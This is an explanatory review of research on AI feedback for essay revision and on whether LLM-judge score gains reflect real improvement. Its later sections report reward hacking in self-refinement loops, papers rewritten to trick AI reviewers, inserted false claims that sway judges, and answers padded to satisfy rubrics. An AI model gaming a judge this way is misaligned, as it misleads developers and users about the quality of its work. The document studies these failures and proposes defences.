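For the revised essays, the effect size (d) was 0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with feedback did better than about 58 per cent of those without it. The effect is small, but the comparison is good because the control group also got a second attempt. The feedback had larger effects on students' motivation (0.36) and positive emotions (0.34) than on their essays.

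*Enhancing university level English proficiency with generative AI* (Chan, Lo and Wong, 2024) also found that essays improved more with feedback from GPT-3.5 than without feedback. The study was a randomised trial with 918 university students in Hong Kong.

Comparing model feedback with human feedback is a more demanding test. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants at the University of Michigan. For one of two assignments, each assistant saw a GPT-4o draft comment for every rubric item and could use, edit or ignore it. For the other, the assistant had the same rubric and a file of old comments but no AI drafts. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to give hints and questions, not answers. For example, a student who had ignored the producers' share of a tax might read "Who is bearing the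 burden of the tax?"

Scores rose from 47 to 69 per cent when the assistants had AI drafts and from 50 to 67 per cent when they did not. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated that the advantage with AI drafts was 5 percentage points (d = 0.50), or about two more rubric items met.

Part of the advantage may come from the amount of feedback. With AI drafts, the assistants wrote an average of 286 words per essay, compared with 157 without, and covered more of the rubric. The scorer also used the same model, the same rubric and much the same procedure as the software that drafted the comments. It may therefore have favoured essays that dealt with the points that the model's comments tend to cover, even though the students, not the model, wrote the revisions. An expert who made 2,100 of the same yes-or-no judgements agreed with the scorer 84.6 per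 cent of the time.

In a smaller trial, *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) gave 70 graduate students either teacher feedback or one of two kinds of AI feedback. The AI feedback written with step-by-step reasoning received higher ratings than the teachers' feedback, but the students who got it did not improve their essays significantly more than the teachers' group did. With about 23 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that better-looking critiques hardly improved a model's revisions.

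None of these trials included a group that received only a grade, so they cannot show how much the advice helps beyond a grade alone. They can show that feedback helps more than revising without it, or how it compares with a teacher's comments.

### Writing on a new task

Meyer and colleagues also had their students write a second essay on a different topic. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), which reviews this and other trials, reports an effect of d = 0.13 on that essay, which was not significant (p = 0.259). The p value implies a standard error of about 0.12, so the plausible range runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.36. That range includes both zero and an effect larger than the one on the revised essays, so the result doesn't show that the feedback had no lasting effect.

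Lu and colleagues gave an optional quiz on the economic ideas in each assignment the day after the final draft was due. Students averaged 59 per cent after feedback with AI drafts and 56 per cent after feedback without them, and the adjusted difference was close to zero. The adjustment held the quality of the revised essay constant, which would hide any learning that came from revising better. That route looks tiny, though. In the researchers' model, each extra percentage point on the revised essay goes with 0.09 points on the quiz, so a 5-point advantage would add

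5 × 0.09 = 0.45 points.

The largest trial suggests that whether improvements carry over to writing without AI depends on what students do before they read the critique. In *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, Ates (2026) randomly assigned 48 sections of first-year science courses to four kinds of feedback. The final analysis included 1,176 students. Over several weeks, the students wrote and revised three scientific arguments. GPT-5 pointed out weaknesses and suggested revisions but was not allowed to rewrite the text. In week 10, the students wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision, without AI. Scores run from 4 to 16.

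| Feedback before revising | Average gain from first draft to revision | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| GPT-5 | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-evaluation, then GPT-5 | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-evaluation, two classmates, then GPT-5 | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Students who went straight to GPT-5's critique improved their drafts more than those who got feedback from classmates (d = 0.25), but scored slightly lower on a later task without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who first judged their own drafts against the rubric did better on both measures, scoring 1.15 points higher on the later task than those who went straight to the critique (d = 0.39).

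GPT-5 had the same instructions in all three AI groups, so the later advantage came from the work the students did around the critique. That work also took time, and Ates notes that the design can't separate its effect from the effect of extra effort. No group evaluated its own drafts without seeing GPT-5's feedback afterwards, so self-evaluation alone might have produced the whole later gain. The students with classmates' feedback had also practised judging by reviewing other people's drafts, which may be why they kept up with the group that went straight to GPT-5.

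Two of the other trials in Chen and colleagues' review had different results. Kinder and colleagues gave 269 trainee teachers either GPT-4's feedback on their own answers or a fixed explanation by an expert. On a new case, those with GPT-4's feedback justified their decisions slightly better, but the decisions were no more accurate. Zhou and colleagues gave programming students GPT-4's explanations of error messages for the first half of each module, and almost all of the benefit disappeared once the explanations were withdrawn.

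When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues' model likewise learned to use critiques on its second attempts, but its first answers usually gained no extra benefit. For both the model and the students, using advice on one piece of work did not reliably improve the next. The model needed distillation to carry the advice over to new work, and the students may have needed self-evaluation.

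### Which kind of feedback leads to better essays

Testing which properties of feedback matter would require many versions of feedback on the same essay and many students to try them. In *FeedEval*, Chu, Kim and Yi (2026) replaced the students with two very small language models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, which revised the essays. They chose small models because these write poorly and so, like learners, have room to benefit from feedback. They acknowledge that the results need checking with real students.

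GPT-5.1 wrote eight pieces of feedback on each quality of a school essay, such as its content or word choice. Three specially trained models then scored the feedback on different properties:

- Specificity: how many of its sentences refer to the essay, and how much of the essay they cover.
- Helpfulness: whether it gives concrete suggestions that a student could carry out.
- Validity: whether it fits the rubric's description of the score that the essay received.

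The small models revised the essays using either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring feedback. An automated scorer found larger improvements with the high-scoring feedback, except in organisation, where the difference was marginal. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the rubric, which described organisation only in broad terms. Three education experts compared 300 pairs of essays revised by the larger of the two models and preferred the version written with high-scoring feedback 70.3 per cent of the time.

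The experts also rated the feedback itself from 1 to 5:

| Property | High-scoring feedback | Low-scoring feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the essay | 3.62 | 1.53 |
| Useful for revision | 4.67 | 1.30 |
| In line with the rubric | 3.02 | 2.05 |

Of the three properties, usefulness for revision differed most, so concrete suggestions are the most likely cause of the better essays. But all three changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. A future test could hold two of them fixed, for instance by removing the suggestions from a piece of feedback and keeping its diagnosis. The experts' comparison also included no essays revised without feedback, so it doesn't show that even the better feedback helped more than revising without any.

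When GPT-5.1 itself picked the best and worst feedback, the feedback it picked as best did not consistently lead to larger improvements. It also had trouble recognising actionable advice. It agreed with the experts on which of two texts was more helpful at most 62 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the trained model. A developer who filters critiques with a general-purpose judge may therefore gain little.

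Chu and colleagues also compared three prompts for writing feedback on essays, using their trained model to score how helpful the feedback was. The prompt with only the rubric produced the most helpful feedback for 50 per cent of essays, the prompt with the rubric and the official score for 41 per cent, and the prompt with only the score for 9 per cent. Including the score made feedback more valid but not more helpful. Essay feedback written without a score also received higher ratings in Stahl and colleagues' study.

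### Ignoring and selecting advice

People often ignore feedback. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) offered AI feedback on more than 20,000 randomly selected peer reviews at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. The feedback pointed out vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks, and reviewers could choose whether to use it. According to CSPaper's *Your review may have been co-authored by AI*, 26.6 per cent of reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews, and 89 per cent of those used at least one suggestion.

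The average effect of offering feedback is therefore smaller than its effect on the people who use it. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* reports that authors' replies were 48 words longer, on average, when the reviewer had been offered feedback. If all of that increase came from the reviews that changed, replies to those reviews would be about 48 / 0.266 ≈ 180 words longer. Looking only at reviewers who made changes would not give a fair estimate, because those reviewers may have been more conscientious to begin with.

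A model in a grading loop cannot skip the critique, since the software puts it in the prompt. The model can still fail to act on the critique, as in *Feedback Friction*, but for different reasons than a student, who may be tired, short of time or satisfied with the grade. Encouraging feedback can help motivate such a student. Meyer and colleagues measured effects on motivation that have no obvious counterpart in a model, so even a reliable gain in students' essays is weak evidence that the same critique would improve a model's answer.

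People also filter out bad advice. iRULER's users accepted or rejected each edit. In Lu and colleagues' trial, students saw only comments that an assistant had approved, and essays improved more when the assistants adopted more of the AI's criticisms. These results therefore apply to advice that a person has checked, but in most commercial grading loops the judge's remarks go straight to the agent.

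## Tests of whether a higher score after revision means a better answer

A critique shows the answering model what the judge rewards. Suppose the judge gives the boiler answer 2 out of 5 on support and writes that it needs more technical detail. The model adds a paragraph on how engineers measure boiler efficiency. The judge raises support to 4 because of the added detail, so the total rises from 56 to 64. Every sentence in the new paragraph may be true, but the homeowner has more to read and still doesn't know whether to repair or replace the boiler.

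*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error.

The bias is whatever the judge rewards apart from quality, such as length, flattery or statements in the answer that it meets the criteria. In the boiler example, the bias rose by 8 points while quality did not rise. Researchers usually study reward hacking in training, but repeated revision can also produce it, because each round changes the answer to fit the judge's feedback.

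A judge's constant bias does not affect the measured gain. If a judge always adds two points, the first and last scores are both two points too high, and the difference between them is correct. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this to detect reward hacking. Fixed biases cannot make one grader's scores rise while a more trusted grader's scores fall, so a growing gap between the two means that the model is learning to raise the first grader's scores without improving its answers.

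### Scores and human ratings over several rounds

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, compared an AI judge with human raters, starting from 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 gave each essay scores from 1 to 10 with written feedback and suggestions, and another copy rewrote the essay. Three people with a background in the humanities then rated each version using the same rubric. No rater saw the feedback, or more than one version from the same run of rewrites.

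GPT-3.5's scores for the original essays were close to the human ratings. As the essays were revised, its scores rose well above the human ratings and levelled off, while the human ratings fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human ratings stopped improving after one round or got worse. The gap between model scores and human ratings was smaller with GPT-4, and the human ratings of its later versions also rose.

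A fresh copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time without the earlier drafts and feedback, gave scores close to the human ones. The model could therefore judge these essays reasonably well, and something about the running conversation inflated its scores. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was widest when the writer and the judge both saw the last three rounds. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with only 23 essays in each setting, a moderate gap could have gone undetected. Pan and colleagues suggest that a writer and a judge with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way. A developer can easily apply the result by having a fresh copy of the judge score the final version.

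*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar loop on patent applications with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. In one condition, the model received the judge's report after each round. In the other, it was told only to revise and improve the draft. The table gives the judge's average scores, out of 10, for nine inventions.

| Reasoning setting of the drafting model | At the start | Round 4, told only to improve | Round 4, with the judge's reports |
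|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 |
| Extra-high | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 |

The reports added about 0.4 points in both cases. At the instant setting, 0.90 of the 1.28-point gain came without them. The same kind of judge wrote the reports and gave the scores, so the 0.4 points might reflect only its own preferences.

A patent attorney scored 22 drafts to check the judge. The attorney's and the judge's overall scores correlated fairly well (0.72), although the judge's were 1.85 points higher on average. The correlation was 0.83 for the figures and 0.62 for the technical disclosure, but only 0.21 for readiness to file, 0.10 for the strength of the claims and 0.04 for resistance to legal objections. A gain in the judge's score is therefore more believable if it comes from better figures than from stronger claims, which define what a patent protects. The low correlation for claims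 may exaggerate the problem, though. The attorney's and the judge's scores for claims differed by only 0.32 points on average, so the drafts may have been too alike for a correlation to show much.

### Papers rewritten for an AI reviewer

Much of a scientific paper's quality lies in its experiments, which rewriting cannot change. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model a paper's text and an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite. They used 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, two rewriting models, three reviewing models and four prompts, one of which told the rewriter to try to trick the reviewer. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a 1-to-10 scale, at a cost of about 25 cents per paper.

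The rewrites added hedges such as "may" and "suggests" and words of emphasis such as "robust". Most of the more substantial edits were new interpretations that the experiments did not support. Baumann and colleagues conclude from this that the papers did not improve. However, they did not have people rate the new versions, and some papers may have become easier to read. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial automated edits raised the overall score of 36 per cent of papers. It calls for a study in which human reviewers read both versions.

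Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, checked whether the revisions dealt with the reviewers' complaints. (This is Rui Li of Peking University, not the Li of *No More Stale Feedback*.) After one revision guided by AI reviews, average scores rose by 0.26 to 0.43 points, depending on the reviewer and on whether a person or a model had written the paper. For 22 papers, the researchers listed the complaints that appeared in reviews of the original but not in reviews of the revision:

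| What the complaint asked for | Number that disappeared | Addressed by the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Something that rewriting could fix | 174 | 81 |
| Something that rewriting could not fix, such as a new baseline | 56 | Not checked |

More than half of the fixable complaints, 93 in all, disappeared although the fault was still there. Li and colleagues reasonably see the 81 real repairs as consistent with the higher scores, but a loop that stops when the judge has no more complaints would have counted the other 93 as repairs too. Some complaints probably vanished by chance, since an AI reviewer can raise different points each time it reads the same paper. Chance may also explain part of the rise in scores, because the researchers revised papers that had scored low the first time, and unusually low scores tend to rise when someone scores the same work again.

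### Machine-written text and longer answers

If judges prefer text by their own model, a reviser that uses the same model can gain points by rewording an answer. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, both rewriting models were GPT models, and the two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers consider this consistent with self-preference, but the GPT reviewers may simply respond more to rewriting of any kind. A test with Claude as the rewriter could show whether they do.

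Li and colleagues had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 human papers. Three AI reviewers scored the machine-written papers higher, by 0.33 points for GPT-5.5, 0.17 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The DeepSeek reviewer did not show the strongest preference, so the bias seems to be towards machine-written text in general more than towards text from the reviewer's own model family. Rewording alone also raised scores, from an average of 5.69 to 5.94 when a model polished 40 per cent of the text of human papers and kept the content.

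Human readers judged the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the machine-written paper. They chose the human-written paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the machine-written one in 10, with three ties. The sample is too small to show that they preferred the human-written papers, but their judgements do not support the AI reviewers' scores.

Length cannot explain that result, because the machine-written papers were shorter. Length matters more when a judge checks answers against a list of things to include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score well on medical rubrics, using a fairly accurate judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the model's answers from before and after training. They preferred the later answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric,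 but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

Without the rubric, judges rated the new answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The new answers were much longer and contained more false claims. The rubrics gave about 90 per cent of their weight to including something, and less than 9 per cent to being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer about boilers should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The experiment concerns training, but feedback on missing items, as in *RefineBench*, pushes a reviser in the same direction.

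### Correct verdicts with poor critiques

A judge can also be right about which answer is better and still give bad advice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with those of people who had seen the same pairs of answers. Among cases where the judge chose the right answer, the critique was flawed 26 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a small judge trained only on the correctness of its verdicts. In mathematics, right answers rarely came with wrong reasoning. A judge that chooses between two answers is right half the time by guessing, so rewarding correct verdicts also reinforces many poor critiques.

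Judges trained in this way wrote repetitive, superficial critiques that dwelt on minor points. One of them used only 1,633 different adjectives and verbs on a set of test questions, and relied on general praise such as "clear" and "comprehensive". The remedy was to add a bonus to the reward:

- A wrong verdict earns 0.
- A right verdict earns 1.
- A right verdict earns a bonus of up to 1 more if the critique's main points match a human critique closely enough.

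The match must exceed 0.5 on the combined measure of precision and recall described earlier, so the boiler critique that scored 0.44 would get no bonus. Minor points don't count, and the measure includes precision because a judge could raise its recall just by listing more faults. After this training, the judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, including "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated".

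A more varied vocabulary doesn't prove that the advice is better, but the researchers also tested the critiques by using them to revise answers. Each judge criticised the same two drafts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro combined the drafts into a new answer, changing only what the critique called for.

| Critique from | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval+) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
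| No critique; one answer by the original model | 62.92% | 77.13% | 3.39% |
| Judge trained on verdicts only | 67.01% | 82.32% | 6.55% |
| Judge trained on verdicts and human critiques | 68.40% | 87.20% | 7.03% |

The mathematics and programming results are the most convincing because their answers can be checked without a judge. The gain from human critiques was modest in mathematics and larger in programming, at about eight of 164 problems. Much of the rise over the first row may come from choosing good drafts and using a stronger model as the editor.

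### How far argument moves a verdict

In the experiments so far, the score changed after the text did. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, kept the text the same and tested whether arguing with the judge changed its verdict. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged borderline cases on questions such as whether a reply was safe or whether a machine had written a passage. The researchers then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that had changed. For verdicts on a scale from 1 to 5, a change generally means a move of at least two points.

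| Challenge | Yes/no verdicts, turn 1 | Yes/no verdicts, turn 10 | 1–5 ratings, turn 1 | 1–5 ratings, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| A false claim that other reviewers disagree | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Arguments that another model adapts to the judge's replies | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

Asking again without any argument, or with trivial changes to the prompt, changed only 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. In the study's main results, scripted challenges changed 25 to 71 per cent of verdicts and adaptive ones changed 62 to 91 per cent. The adaptive range is higher than one would expect from the table, probably because a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded.

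Where the correct verdict was known, 56 to 63 per cent of the changes of verdict under scripted pressure were for the worse, and 70 per cent under adaptive pressure. If a judge is right on 60 per cent of yes-or-no cases, and pressure overturns right and wrong verdicts equally often, 60 per cent of the changes will be for the worse, even if the arguments aren't especially misleading. The arguments gave the judges little help in telling their right verdicts from their wrong ones.

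Most judges are never challenged on their verdicts, but a revised answer can itself contain an argument that might sway the judge. The boiler answer could add that "three heating engineers have confirmed these figures", which resembles the false claim in the table. *Jagged Judges* tested challenges made in conversation, not claims inside an answer, and its hard cases inflate some of the rates. On an ordinary sample from one set of safety questions, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower than on the hard cases, but adaptive arguments changed about the same share.

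### Remedies and their limits

An outside grader helps most when the judge in the loop is weak. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained their model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had the panel of three stronger models check the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of them early in training and 65 per cent later. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. But the same panel preferred the longer, less accurate answers when it used the rubric, so an outside grader should also compare the two versions without the rubric. The grader should also be independent of the critic's training. In *CriticGen* it was not, because GPT-5 both wrote the training data and graded the rewrites.

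The grader also has to see the material that the answer depends on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that had three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house but replied that they didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot. A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the original article removed 82 per cent of the gain in precision from the article.

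Developers can also hide some of the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, so the model never trains on the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins. In revision, developers can hide criteria by giving feedback on half of a checklist and grading on the other half, as Lee and colleagues did. Ye and colleagues' comparison of training requests with new ones served a similar purpose. None of these methods detects a fault that no criterion mentions.

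Tests with known answers avoid the judge's taste altogether. Kumar and colleagues used a program to check whether answers obeyed explicit instructions, such as a limit on length:

| What the model received before revising | Instructions obeyed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the first answer stands | 84% |
| A request to revise | 87% |
| Feedback from a judge that had not seen the task | 70% |
| A complete list of the instructions it had broken | 90% |

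The poor feedback did more damage with each round. A judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed instructions did nearly as much harm, and a real product could easily have such a judge. Without the program, a developer might not have noticed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that raised a system's score from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by imitating words that the judge rewarded. From the score alone, this looked the same as a real improvement. After six rounds of work on it, a judge agreed exactly with the reference labels on only 28 of 54 cases.

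When no program can check the answer, human ratings are the best evidence, and Pan and colleagues' design is a good model because the raters judged each version without seeing its history. Developers who can collect only a few ratings could use them on cases where several judges disagree. In *Jagged Judges*, verdicts in those cases were the most likely to change under pressure. Human critiques also make automatic checks more reliable. On 49 examples in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73 per cent of the time on its own, and 92 per cent of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique.

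The easiest safeguard is to keep the earlier version when the revision is worse, which would have avoided the 14-percentage-point drop in the third row of the table above. But it is hard to tell which version is worse. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), a study of how self-refinement amplifies a model's bias toward its own output, describes a loop that accepts a revision only if the model itself rates it higher. A biased model would then keep the changes it is biased toward.

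Even an unbiased judge will overstate the gain when the highest-scoring version is chosen, because random error affects which version scores highest. Suppose an answer goes through five revisions that don't improve or worsen it, and the judge's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the six scores will be about 1.27 points above the true level on average. To remove this error, a developer can choose a version using one set of scores, then score it and the original again to measure the gain.
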